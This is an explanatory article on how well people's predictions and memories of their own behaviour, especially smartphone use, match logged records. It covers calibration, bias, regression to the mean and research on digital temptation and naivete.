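# How well people predict their own behaviour

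## How a self-prediction is checked against a record

A self-prediction is a person's statement of what they will do. People make them all the time, such as when they say that an essay will take until Thursday, that they'll vote, or that they'll go to the gym twice a week. Researchers, employers and pollsters ask for them because asking is easy and nobody else has observed the person for as long. Psychologists, economists and software engineers have all studied how accurate these predictions are by writing them down, waiting, and comparing them with a record of what happened. The most useful record is a log, which doesn't depend on memory, such as a gym's entry data or a phone's count of screen time.

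Daily phone use is an easy place to start. Each morning, a person can predict how many minutes they will spend on their phone that day, and the phone records the actual number, though imperfectly. Two weeks of this give fourteen errors to examine, whereas a student's prediction about their thesis gives only one.

### Prediction, estimate, intention, goal

A self-prediction is different from a retrospective estimate, an intention or a goal. If someone says of her phone, "I'll use it for about two and a half hours today", she is making a self-prediction. "I used it for about three hours yesterday" is a retrospective estimate, made from memory. "I want to use it less" is an intention, which is what she plans or wants to do, whatever she expects. "Two hours at most" is a goal, a level she is trying to hit. If she sets that goal but predicts three hours, and the log then shows three hours, she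 has missed her goal but her prediction is exactly right.

Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram*, collected predictions, estimates and logs of phone use for the same days from 25 US college students over two weeks. Each morning the students predicted that day's minutes in several kinds of app, estimated the previous day's minutes from memory, and copied the logged figures from the phone's usage summary. The daily averages were 378 minutes predicted, 392 remembered and 382 logged. However, some students told the interviewers that they felt pressure to meet the number they had predicted. Because asking for a prediction can change what people do, a close match with the log is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

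Intentions are a bigger problem because researchers confuse them with predictions. In its guidance on measuring intentions in health research, the US National Cancer Institute treats an intention as a plan and an expectation as a prediction. Its sample questions can differ by a single word, as in "I intend to exercise regularly over the next 2 weeks" and "I expect to exercise regularly over the next 2 weeks". It also cites a review of 154 studies, of which 20 used pure intention questions, 40 used expectation questions and 88 used a blend of both.

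The wording of a question can make a considerable difference to how well people's predictions match their later behaviour. Armitage, Norman and Alganem (2015), in *Expectations Are More Predictive of Behavior than Behavioral Intentions*, asked 152 students on a Thursday about drinking alcohol the coming Sunday, then asked them on the Monday what they had drunk. They compared the answers using correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. Agreement with "I intend to drink alcohol next Sunday" had a correlation of .22 with the amount students reported drinking, compared with .41 for answers to "How likely is it that you will drink alcohol next Sunday?" The students reported their drinking from memory, though only a day later. People can also firmly intend to do something while doubting that they will. In a second study, 141 people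 starting at weight-loss clinics in Kuwait City gave an average rating above 6 on a 7-point scale for intending to lose weight, but a clearly lower one for how likely they thought it was.

Asking people what they *should* do is different from asking them to predict what they will do. In *To Stop or Not to Stop*, Zheng and Choe (2026) interrupted 37 Android users during phone use, had them rate from 1 to 10 whether they should stop or continue, and logged how much longer the session lasted. Someone who answers 2, near the "stop" end of the scale, and scrolls for another forty minutes has failed to do what she thought she should. She hasn't made a wrong prediction, because nobody asked her how long she would continue.

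People can interpret even a plain request for a prediction in different ways. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) describe asking software developers how long a programming task would take them and, immediately afterwards, what they had meant by the number. For 37% it was the time needed if nothing went wrong, for 27% the most likely time, for 5% a time they had an even chance of keeping to, and for 9% a time they were very likely to keep to. The other 22% didn't know. A researcher who scores all of those numbers as best guesses will mistake some differences in interpretation for optimism.

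### Five invented days

The numbers in this table are invented. They show one person's predicted and logged phone use in minutes.

| Day | Predicted | Logged | Error | Error after adding 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 180 | −30 | −5 |
| 2 | 140 | 150 | −10 | +15 |
| 3 | 160 | 200 | −40 | −15 |
| 4 | 150 | 170 | −20 | +5 |
| 5 | 150 | 175 | −25 | 0 |

Bias is the average of prediction minus outcome. The five errors add up to −125, so the bias is −25 minutes, which means the predictions were too low on average. Absolute error is the size of a miss regardless of direction. Its average, the mean absolute error, is also 25 minutes here, but only because every prediction was too low. If she had been 25 minutes too high as often as 25 minutes too low, her bias would be zero and her mean absolute error would still be 25 minutes. Research on time predictions shows roughly this pattern overall.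 Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen put the average error at 20–30%, with about as much overestimation as underestimation.

The correlation between the predictions and the log is about 0.98. She correctly predicted which day would be her lightest and which would be her heaviest. Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so someone who predicted exactly half of her actual minutes every day would score a perfect 1. The 0.98 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five predictions are 150 minutes and the correlation depends entirely on the two that differ, for days 2 and 3.

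Still, her predictions are informative as well as biased, and a steady bias is the easier fault to correct. Adding 25 minutes to each prediction reduces the mean absolute error from 25 minutes to 8. Also stretching the predictions around their average by a factor of 2.5 reduces it to 2 minutes. But both corrections were calculated from the same days they are tested on, so she shouldn't expect a 2-minute error on day six, and only new days can show whether either correction holds.

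Self-predictions can also be compared with the base rate, which is how much or how often the person has done the thing before and takes no insight to use. Suppose her earlier weeks averaged 175 minutes a day. Predicting 175 every morning would have given a mean absolute error of 12, which is lower than the error of her raw predictions but higher than that of the corrected ones. If people know something special about their own next day, their predictions should be more accurate than the base rate.

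Suppose she had also given a range each morning, saying she was 80% sure that her use would fall between 120 and 185 minutes. Her logged use is within the range on four days and outside it on day 3. The hit rate, the share of outcomes within the predicted time or range, is therefore 80%, which matches her stated confidence. A range of 0 to 1,440 minutes would have hit every day but been uninformative, so a hit rate should be reported with the width of the range. The stated probability should be reported too, because without it readers can't judge whether a range such as "between 900 and 1,100 work hours" misses too often or too rarely.

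A single-number prediction can also mean different things. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with a made-up spread of commuting times in which the most likely drive takes 30 minutes, but only about 30% of drives take 30 minutes or less. Half take 36 minutes or less, and 90% take 55 minutes or less. Any of these three times would be an honest answer to "how long does it take you to get to work?", but the share of drives that finish within the predicted time depends on which one is given.

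### Right on average, wrong in particular

Errors cancel across people and across kinds of behaviour, as they do across days. In the student data of Bhat and colleagues, the morning predictions of total use came within 4 minutes of the log on average. Split by kind of app, the predictions were 13 minutes too high for entertainment, 5 too high for shopping and food, 2 too high for creative apps, 10 too low for productivity and 14 too low for social apps. These errors add up to about 45 minutes a day, but the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel in the prediction of total use.

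Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, found the same thing across people, using retrospective estimates. An app on the Android phones of 495 American adolescents, about 14 years old, logged their use for three weeks. The logged average was 4.89 hours a day and the average they reported afterwards was 4.73, but the correlation between report and log was only 0.45. For social media, the team compared the log with what the adolescents had said about a typical day in the past year. The averages differed by only 12 minutes, but 22% of the adolescents reported at least half an hour more than the log showed, and 31% at least half an hour less. Some of these differences may reflect real changes in use, since the question covered a year and the log three weeks. Even so, reports that describe a group well can be a poor guide to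 an individual's use.

### Checking a stated chance

Many self-predictions concern a yes or a no: will you vote, will you go to the gym tomorrow? The best answer to such a question is a probability, and the usual way to score it is the Brier score. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the predictions, and lower is better. If someone gives an 80% chance of going to the gym on each of five days and goes on four of them, her score is

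(4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8²) / 5 = 0.16.

Saying 50% every time always earns 0.25.

A person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the things they give an 80% chance happen. No single outcome can test this. Someone who gives an 80% chance of going out and then stays at home may still be well calibrated, because about one in five such predictions should fail. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an early review of the research, gives an extreme example. One false statement does not discredit a probability of .7, but if a judge gives .7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 turn out to be true, the judge is badly calibrated. The review's method for drawing a calibration curve is to collect many probabilities from a person, sort them into bands such as .60 to .69, and plot the share that came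 true in each band against the average probability stated. If the person is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal.

Five days, let alone one, are too few to show whether someone's 80% ranges really catch 80% of her days. The invented 80% range in the earlier example caught four days out of five. A person whose "80%" ranges really catch only half of her days would still catch at least four out of five about 19% of the time, if the days are independent. Over fifty days, she would almost never catch forty or more. According to the review, when people gave ranges meant to hold the true value 98% of the time, 20 to 50% of the true values fell outside. Those ranges mostly concerned facts and quantities unrelated to the people themselves, so they show how large calibration errors can be but give little direct evidence of how well people know their own habits.

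Calibration alone isn't enough, either. If a man goes to the gym on five days out of ten and predicts 50% every morning, he is perfectly calibrated, but his predictions don't help us tell which days he will go. If he instead says 80% on five mornings and goes on four of those days, and says 20% on the other five and goes on one, he is still perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score is 0.16 instead of 0.25. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, whose method Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, split the score into parts that show this difference. It equals the uncertainty in the events, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus "resolution", which measures how well the predictions separate likely days from unlikely ones. The man's improvement of 0.09 comes entirely from resolution, since he is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

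Confidence can also be biased. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) used 500 general-knowledge questions to measure this bias, which they defined as the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers. Twelve untrained people were overconfident by about 6 percentage points. Eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, had overcorrected and were underconfident by about 7 points. The two groups did not differ significantly on Murphy's calibration penalty, which ignores whether people are overconfident or underconfident.

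Ideally, researchers compute these measures separately for each person, because pooling can hide opposite errors. If half of a group is overconfident and half underconfident, the combined curve may still lie on the diagonal. Researchers often have to pool anyway, because one person may not supply enough outcomes for a curve. For example, a student hands in one thesis, and a voter faces one election day.

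### The log must measure what the question asked

These measures are meaningful only if the prediction and the record are about the same thing. The National Cancer Institute describes the principle of compatibility, a rule from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein that the question and the behaviour should match in action, target, context and time. For example, a count of how often someone fastens their seat belt is a poor check on their intention to "drive safely".

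A self-report and a log can differ because they cover different activity. In the adolescent study, participants reported 2.48 hours of gaming a day, while their phones logged 0.52. The question covered every device, but the log covered only the phone. The adolescents said about a third of their gaming happened on phones, which comes to roughly 50 minutes a day, against 31 logged. The difference in devices therefore probably explains most of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. The adolescents said 94% of their social media use was on phones, and those figures were much closer, with 1.63 hours reported and 1.64 logged.

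The period a question asks about may also not match the period a log covers. *The Conceptual and Methodological Mayhem of “Screen Time”* gives as an example of a common question how many hours a person used "in a typical day last week". A log of that week records seven separate days, so researchers must decide whether to compare the answer with their mean or their median, which can differ if one day included a long train journey. In *Passive Sensing of Preteens’ Smartphone Use*, children's reports about the logged weeks agreed with the log on average, but their reports about the four weeks before logging began were well below it. The children may have remembered those earlier weeks badly, or they may have used their phones less, and researchers can't tell which without a log for that period.

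A self-prediction can't be fully checked if the behaviour is measured before the predicted period ends. Armitage and colleagues point to an earlier weight study that asked people about preventing weight gain over the next six months but weighed them after eight weeks. Someone who expected to slip in month five could have been right, but the eight-week weighing could not have shown it.

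## Phone use from memory compared with the phone's log

People who predict tomorrow's phone use have to start from an estimate of their current use, which comes from memory unless they have looked it up. Researchers have compared such estimates with phone logs many times, and the two agree poorly.

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies…*, pooled the existing research. They registered their plan in advance, searched five research databases and a collection of dissertations, went through five journals by hand and asked on social media for unpublished data. Studies had to be in English, date from 2007 or later and include both self-reports and logs of digital media use. The search returned 12,132 results, and the analysis included 47 records.

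The team took 66 correlations between reported and logged phone use from 44 studies, with a combined sample of 52,007. The pooled correlation was 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.42. Reports are therefore a weak guide to who uses their phone more. If reported and logged use both followed a bell curve, then for two people picked at random, the one who reported more use would also have logged more about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

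The correlation was similar for phones (0.38) and social media (0.35), and for time spent (0.38) and counts such as pickups or calls (0.34). Questionnaires about "problematic" use, which some researchers treat as a stand-in for heavy use, had a lower pooled correlation of 0.25. *Do Smartphone Usage Scales Predict Behavior?* (Ellis, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) compared both approaches in 238 iPhone owners. A single estimate of daily minutes correlated 0.48 with the phone's log, while none of ten popular questionnaires about phone use and "addiction" correlated above 0.40.

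### Do people underestimate their use?

Parry and colleagues compared groups' average reported phone use with their average logged use, drawing 49 comparisons from 30 studies. The reported average was too low in 23 comparisons, too high in 23, and within 5% of the log in the other 3. The pooled estimate was that reports were 21% too high, but the interval ran from 6% too low to 54% too high. The data therefore don't establish that people generally overestimate their phone use, and they don't support the common claim that people underestimate it.

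The disagreement between studies matters more here than the average. In one study of 45 people, participants reported an average of 73 minutes, but their logs showed an average of 4, a ratio of 18. Leaving that study out only lowers the pooled ratio to 1.18. A rough calculation from the spread Parry and colleagues give suggests that a new study's ratio could easily fall between 0.4 and 3.7.

The 41 phone comparisons alone don't support the claim either, since their pooled ratio of reported to logged use was 1.07, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.35. The direction of the error may depend on the question. Reports of time were 29% too high (interval 1% to 66% too high), while reports of counts were 20% too low (interval 43% too low to 11% too high). The difference between the two narrowly missed statistical significance.

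People seem to check their phones more often than they think, but it's much less clear that they also underestimate the time they spend on them. The iPhone owners in the study by Ellis and colleagues estimated an average of 46 pickups a day, while their phones logged 86. Their estimates of time were much closer, at 227 minutes a day against 233 logged. In *Beyond Self-Report*, an early study of about two dozen people, participants estimated 37 uses a day and their phones logged 85. They estimated 4.1 hours of use and the phones logged 5.1, a difference that could have been due to chance in so small a group.

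### How people arrive at a number

Suppose a survey asks a woman how many minutes a day she used her phone last week. To answer from memory alone, she would have to recall every time she picked it up, judge how long each use lasted, add up the times and divide by seven. At 86 pickups a day, she would have to recall about 600 uses. Many lasted seconds, and many happened while she was doing something else, such as cooking or talking. Parry and colleagues point out that people struggle to remember behaviour that is frequent and part of daily life, because the occasions are hard to tell apart.

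Someone asked how long she uses her phone each day can't count the minutes from memory, so she has to infer a total. She might add up the stretches that stand out in a typical day, such as 30 minutes in bed, 40 on the train, 20 at lunch and an hour in the evening, and answer "two and a half hours". If she also made 70 quick checks of about a minute each, her answer is 70 minutes too low. Or she might use a rule of thumb, such as ten minutes of phone use for every waking hour. Over sixteen hours that gives 160 minutes, but fifteen minutes an hour would give 240, and neither figure would feel wrong to her. These numbers are invented, but they show why errors can go in either direction and why two people with identical habits can give very different answers.

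The evidence for this account is mostly indirect. If people built up their total from remembered episodes, someone who recalled more pickups should also tend to report more minutes. In Ellis and colleagues' data, estimated pickups and estimated minutes correlated at only 0.22, compared with 0.39 for logged pickups and logged minutes. The average time estimate was also close to the log, even though people missed nearly half of their pickups. This may be because the forgotten pickups were mostly short, but it would also be expected if people judge the total directly.

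People may report their use more accurately when they don't have to estimate it in minutes. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, asked 103 people, mostly young women and many with an eating disorder, how often they had used TikTok in the past month, on a scale from "never" to "constantly". The participants then requested their data files from TikTok and shared them with the researchers. Their answers had rank correlations of 0.55 with the number of videos the app had delivered and 0.65 with the number of sessions. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people can make a broad judgement without reconstructing and adding up their use, as they must to estimate hours.

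The answers still showed very little about amounts. Among the people who answered "sometimes", one had received 99 videos in the month and another 19,526. People presumably meant different things by "sometimes", so the scale can rank them roughly correctly without showing how far apart they are. It would not help someone predict how many minutes they will use their phone tomorrow.

### Why heavy users look like underestimators

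Researchers often find that accuracy depends on how much people use their phones, and Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors are systematic. But random error alone can produce some of this pattern. The following table shows nine invented people, three at each level of logged use.

| Logged minutes | Their three estimates | Average estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120, 120, 240 | 160 | +40 |
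| 240 | 120, 240, 360 | 240 | 0 |
| 360 | 240, 360, 360 | 320 | −40 |

The average error in the table is zero, but light users seem to overestimate their phone use by 40 minutes and heavy users to underestimate theirs by 40. This pattern comes from regression to the mean, not denial. People with the highest logged use have more room to err downwards than upwards, and the reverse is true for people with the lowest.

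Sorting the same nine people by their estimates reverses the pattern. The three who estimated 360 minutes logged 240, 360 and 360, an average of 320, so people who report heavy use appear to overestimate. The three who estimated 120 minutes logged an average of 160, so they appear to underestimate. A psychological explanation of why heavy users underestimate would have to account for both results.

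This pattern depends on the estimates being about as spread out as the log, or less. If people knew their true figure and added a random error to it, their estimates would be more spread out than the log, and heavy users would be right on average. Inferring a total from a typical day or a rule of thumb works differently, because it pulls unusual people towards an ordinary answer. In the study by Ellis and colleagues, the spread was similar for estimates and logs (standard deviations of 128 and 119 minutes). The average estimate to expect from people with a given log is then

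226.6 + 0.48 × (128.4 / 119.4) × (log − 232.7).

For people whose logs are 100 minutes above average, at about 333 minutes, the formula gives 278, which is 54 minutes too low. For people 100 minutes below average, at about 133, it gives 175, which is 42 too high. The correlation of 0.48 and the similar spreads are enough to produce these gaps, so heavy users need not be especially unaware of their phone use.

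An unusual week can produce the same pattern even when memory is perfect. Suppose two people both average 240 minutes over the year and both know it. If one logs 300 in the week of the study and the other logs 180, the first will seem to underestimate by an hour and the second to overestimate by an hour.

### Does it help to ask sooner?

If forgetting were the main problem, people should be much more accurate about today than about the past two weeks. Tkaczyk, Tancoš and colleagues (2024), in *(In)accuracy and convergent validity…*, tested this with 137 Czech adolescents, aged about 15 on average. For 14 days, an app on their Android phones recorded every second whether the screen was on. Each evening the app asked how long they had used the phone that day. On day 15 it asked about a typical school day and a typical day off during those two weeks.

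| | Average report (minutes) | Average log (minutes) | Bias | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each evening, about that day | 200 | 232 | −32 | 0.40 |
| Once, about a typical day | 257 | 312 | −55 | 0.31 |

The logged averages differ because the daily comparison covered phone use only until the adolescent answered the evening question, while the other covered all 24 hours. The evening reports look a little better on both measures, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only about 100 people in each comparison, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

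The evening reports also distinguished poorly between days of heavy and light use. Within the same person, daily reported and logged use correlated at only 0.29, and at 0.11 for checks lasting 15 seconds or less. The adolescents answered within hours of the behaviour, so they had little time to forget it. More likely, they never formed a usable memory of most of it, which fits the account of people inferring a total. Tkaczyk and colleagues offer a similar explanation and also suggest fatigue, because people who answer the same question every day may stop trying. They cite an earlier study by Verbeij and colleagues in which repeated reports of social media use during the study were less accurate than a survey afterwards, and became less accurate over time.

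Zhao and colleagues' data, from a large American study of adolescent development called ABCD, are more favourable to recent recall. Adolescents' reports for the three logged weeks correlated with the log at 0.45, compared with only 0.18 for their reports of a typical day in the past year. For social media, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.50. But the log covered only those three weeks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fresher memory from that of asking about the same period as the log.

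A study by Irmer and Schmiedek, cited by Griffiths and colleagues, contrasts with the Czech data. People rated their daily use of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube on a five-point scale. Within the same person, the ratings correlated at 0.77 to 0.95 with that day's logged minutes. Those figures are remarkably high for a five-point scale, and someone should repeat the study before anyone relies on them. When people report minutes from memory, shortening the recall period from two weeks to a day seems to improve accuracy only slightly, if at all.

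### When the log is wrong

The phone's log, treated as accurate so far, also has errors. Some are large enough to determine whether a group appears to underestimate or overestimate its phone use.

Wenz, Keusch and Bach (2024), in *Measuring Smartphone Use*, compared survey answers with app logs for 1,204 German adults, whose phones had been tracked for a median of 47 days. Participants reported 229 minutes of use on an ordinary day, while their phones logged an average of 112. The mean absolute error was 157 minutes, nearly all of it from people who reported more use than their phones had logged.

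Participants' estimates of their phone use were twice the logged time, but the log may have missed some of that use. Participants could pause the tracking whenever they liked, and 96% had the app on only one phone, so any use of a second phone would be missing. In the survey, 79% said they visited websites on their phones, while the tracking data showed only 15% doing so even once. It's hard to believe that the other 85% went weeks without opening a web page, so the log, or the way the researchers sorted apps into activities, probably missed a good deal of browsing. If some of that time is also missing from the 112 minutes, participants remembered their phone use more accurately than the comparison suggests.

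Other faults make the log too high. Parry and colleagues warn that some trackers count apps running in the background as active use, so music playing on a phone in someone's pocket could be recorded as screen time. When people share a phone, the log can also count someone else's use as the owner's. The Czech app counted every second the screen was lit, even if nobody was looking at it. If a phone lay lit on a desk for about half an hour a day, that would account for the 32-minute underestimate in the evening reports. Nobody knows whether this happened. The Czech log also had gaps, most of them under ten minutes, which together averaged about a quarter of each waking day. If people used their phones during those gaps, the true underestimate was larger.

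Even a log that works properly depends on a definition of use. The Czech team counted time with the screen on, and Zhao and colleagues counted time with an app in the foreground. Culverhouse, Adair and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children*, counted time with an Android phone unlocked, but for iPhones they had to use Apple's own total, and Apple doesn't publish how it calculates that. In the Android data, they cut any session longer than six hours to ten minutes because they thought it was probably an error. This affected only 9 of 64,644 sessions, but a single false eight-hour session would add over an hour to someone's daily average for the week.

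Two analyses of the ABCD study seem to disagree because they compared phone logs with reports of different things. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, the reported and logged averages were within ten minutes of each other. In *Passively sensing smartphone use in teens with rates of use by sex*, which covers 1,415 participants from the same study, phones logged about 5 hours a day, two hours more than the adolescents had reported. The reports in the first analysis covered every screen, whereas those in the second covered only smartphones. Phone use must therefore have been only part of the total reported in the first analysis, so the close match between its averages is partly a coincidence.

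In the data of Zhao and colleagues, the median report was 3.57 hours a day and the median log was 4.62, a gap of about an hour. The means were close despite this gap because some adolescents gave extremely high answers, up to 24 hours a day.

### How many days of logging are enough

A log of one day may catch someone on a long train journey or at a wedding. Culverhouse and colleagues worked out how many days a researcher needs, using a full week of data from each of 229 American parents and other carers of young children. They began with the reliability of a single day, meaning the share of the variation in daily totals that comes from stable differences between people. It was 0.69 on Android and 0.71 on iPhones. If one day has reliability *R*, the average of *k* days has reliability

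*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

For two Android days this gives 2 × 0.69 / 1.69, or about 0.82, above the usual standard of 0.80. To allow for uncertainty in the single-day figure, the team recommends three days, including at least one weekend day because these carers used their phones less on weekends. Ellis and colleagues cite an earlier recommendation of five days to capture typical weekly duration of use.

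Culverhouse and colleagues limit their result to the average for the week they sampled. Three days in March may give a fair idea of that week, but they don't show what someone does in August. The 0.80 standard also concerns how well the average separates one person from another. Someone who wants her own baseline will need more days if her phone use varies a lot from day to day.

Short logging periods can't explain much of the poor agreement between memory and log. If everyone knew their weekly average perfectly and researchers logged only one day of that week, a single-day reliability of 0.69 would still give a correlation of about 0.83 (the square root of 0.69) between estimate and log. Parry and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.38.

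### From a remembered past to a predicted future

An error about past use can carry over into a prediction. A Czech teenager who matched the averages in the single survey would use her phone for 312 minutes a day but believe she used it for 257. If she decided to cut down by half an hour, she would predict 227 minutes for the next day. If she then cut down by exactly that much, she would use it for 282 minutes, 55 more than she predicted. A researcher who saw only the prediction and the log might conclude that she had overrated her self-control, but the whole error would have come from her estimate of how much she usually used her phone.

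The teenager could correct her prediction by checking the phone's log first, but predictions made with that knowledge need to be considered separately. To find out why a prediction failed, researchers can ask for an estimate of past use at the same time as the prediction. If the teenager's estimate for yesterday and her prediction for tomorrow are both 55 minutes too low, faulty memory is the likely cause. If only the prediction is wrong, the error must come from how she expects to behave or from what happens tomorrow.

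## Forecasts of future phone use

In the spring of 2020, about 2,000 American adults predicted how much they would use the most tempting apps on their phones. Just before each prediction, they read how much they had used those apps over the past three weeks, so they didn't have to rely on memory, which is a poor guide to phone use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited them for *Digital Addiction* through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phones or social media. Every five seconds, an app that participants installed on their Android phones recorded which app was open. The tempting apps were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which at the start took up 153 of the average participant's 333 minutes of daily phone use. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who stayed to the end.

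The surveys were three weeks apart. In three of them, participants read their recent daily average for these apps and then predicted their average for the next three weeks, and for one or two three-week periods after that. To encourage careful predictions, the researchers promised to pick one prediction at random when the study ended and pay for it if it was within 15 minutes a day of the logged average. They offered each participant either $1 or $5, chosen by coin flip.

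The experiment also tested two ways of cutting phone use. The researchers paid a random quarter of participants to use the six kinds of app less for three weeks, and gave a random 60% a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. The control group, just under 600 people, got neither.

### A small bias and large errors

The control group underestimated their phone use over the next three weeks by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, about 4% of their use (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 7.7 minutes). They underestimated it after all three surveys, although each time they had just read their actual figure. Predictions made three weeks further ahead were off by about the same amount.

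If participants had just repeated the latest figure they had been shown, their first two predictions would have been about 5 minutes a day too high on average, by a rough calculation from the paper's numbers. Average use started at about 153 minutes a day and was about 143 in the control group in the third period. The second figure is calculated from the paper's report that a change of 56 minutes was 39% of that group's average. Participants' own predictions were too low by about as much, because they cut down by less than they expected.

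Individuals' errors were much larger than the bias. According to the paper's appendix, people who could earn $1 for an accurate prediction missed by an average of 35 minutes a day, or about 30% of their average use of about 117 minutes. These figures probably cover all the groups, because that average use is well below the control group's. If the errors followed a bell curve, only about a quarter of the predictions would have come within the 15 minutes needed to win the reward.

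Among people who could earn $5, predictions missed by an average of 33 minutes. The larger reward seems to have made predictions slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance (95% interval from 5.2 minutes better to 0.4 worse). That reward had no clear effect on the bias. Allcott and colleagues call this effect a "tightly estimated zero", but that overstates the precision, since the interval runs from a shift of 5.5 minutes downwards to 1.1 upwards, and the bias they want to explain is only 6 minutes.

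The experiment also provides little evidence about how a large payment for accuracy would affect predictions. Each participant made eight predictions and only one counted, so the $5 reward was worth about 60 cents per prediction, even to someone sure to be right.

### Predicting the effect of a payment

Before learning whether they would be paid to use the apps less, participants predicted how they would respond to the offer. It was $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150, or $2.50 for every hour not spent on the apps. On average, participants expected to cut their use by 52 minutes a day, and those who got the offer cut it by 56 minutes (interval 50 to 62).

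The accuracy of this forecast is impressive, because few participants are likely to have had such an offer before. An appendix table gives the expected cut as 45 minutes rather than 52, which would make it a clear underestimate, but 52 fits better with the paper's other figures. Participants also correctly expected some of the reduction to last after the payments stopped. The paid group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the following three weeks and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

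People may predict how they would respond to a payment for cutting their phone use more accurately than they predict their ordinary use, because they can treat the prediction as a target. Someone who says she would cut her use by an hour for $50 can check her progress in the app every evening.

### Temptation and naivete

Allcott and colleagues attribute the control group's low predictions to naivete, which means underestimating how much temptation will change one's later choices. In their model, gamma (γ) is the actual temptation, measured in dollars per hour. When the moment comes, people use their phones as if each hour were worth γ dollars more to them than they thought beforehand. Gamma-tilde (γ̃) is the temptation they foresee. If γ̃ is smaller than γ, they predict too little use.

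In the simpler version of the model, use in hours per day is

actual use = (*A* + γ) / 2.68

predicted use = (*A* + γ̃) / 2.68

where *A* stands for everything else that affects use, such as taste and habit. The 2.68 comes from the payment experiment. An offer of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, and 2.50 / 0.93 is about 2.68. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

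actual use − predicted use = (γ − γ̃) / 2.68.

The control group used the apps for 6.1 minutes more than it predicted, so γ − γ̃ is about $0.27 an hour. To find γ, the researchers assume that the time limits removed temptation completely. The limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks, which puts γ at $1.09 an hour. People therefore failed to foresee about a quarter of the temptation (0.27 / 1.09).

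The next table applies these estimates to someone who uses the apps for 143 minutes a day, 24 of them because of temptation. The last column shows the model's estimate of what three weeks of limits would be worth to her.

| | Use she would choose in advance | Use she predicts | Actual use | Value of limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees all the temptation | 119 | 143 | 143 | $4.40 |
| Foresees three quarters of it | 119 | 137 | 143 | $2.50 |
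| Foresees none of it | 119 | 119 | 143 | $0 |

The person in the top row predicts her phone use perfectly but still uses her phone more than she would like, so an accurate prediction is not evidence of self-control. She also has the most reason to want limits. The person in the bottom row also uses her phone more than she would like, but she expects to do exactly what she now thinks best, so she sees no point in a tool that would stop her. Someone in between underestimates her future use but still wants some help limiting it.

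Most participants wanted limits. About 89% of the group with the tool at some point set limits tight enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. However, the surveys walked them through setting the limits, and the researchers suspect that the tool would have had less effect without that. When asked to choose between the tool and various sums of money, people on average valued three more weeks of it at $4.20.

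That is close to the value in the top row and well above the one in the middle row. Taken at face value, people's willingness to pay suggests either that they foresaw nearly all of the temptation or that it was stronger than $1.09 an hour. Allcott and colleagues prefer the second explanation, and their other methods give estimates of γ up to about $3 an hour. If γ were $3, the unforeseen $0.27 would be only 9% of the temptation, so the estimate that a quarter of it was unforeseen is uncertain.

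### Is it really naivete?

The estimate of naivete is the 6.1-minute bias converted into dollars, so it isn't separate evidence that people are naive. The conversion assumes that unforeseen temptation is the only reason for the bias, though the researchers acknowledge that other assumptions are possible.

The group with time limits offers a better test. If limits remove temptation, this group had no temptation to overlook, and its predictions should have been right on average. After three weeks with the tool, people in this group predicted they would use their phones only 10.5 minutes a day less than people without it, but the actual difference was 22.3 minutes. Combined with the control group's bias, this implies that their predictions were roughly 6 minutes too *high*. The appendix figures, which seem to cover all the groups, fit this, with predictions between 0 and 2 minutes too high on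 average.

The model doesn't explain that result. Perhaps people expected to give up on their limits, or to override them more often than they did. Most could postpone a limit, some without waiting. Unfamiliarity with the tool is not a good explanation, because they had just read how little they had used the apps over the past three weeks. People underestimated their use without limits and overestimated it with them. General optimism about one's phone use would not produce both errors.

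The reward could have made predictions too low. People earned it if their prediction was within 15 minutes of their actual use, so the best answer was the most likely result, which can differ from the average. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 90% chance that she will average 130 minutes and a 10% chance that a bad few weeks will push her to 190. Her expected use is 136 minutes, but to win the reward she should answer 130. If many people reasoned like this, their predictions would be 6 minutes too low on average, even without any naivete. Whether they did depends on how lopsided their uncertainty was, which nobody measured. Raising the reward from $1 to $5 couldn't reveal the problem, because the best answer was the same for both amounts.

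The researchers also capped errors at 60 minutes, moving any prediction that was further than that from the person's actual use to 60 minutes away. They had committed to this rule in advance. It stops a few extreme predictions from dominating the average, but it can also distort the bias a lot. If nine people predicted perfectly and a tenth predicted 60 minutes but used 240, the true bias would be −18 minutes and the capped bias would be −6. Capping large overestimates would have the opposite effect, so the bias without the cap could be bigger or smaller than 6.1 minutes.

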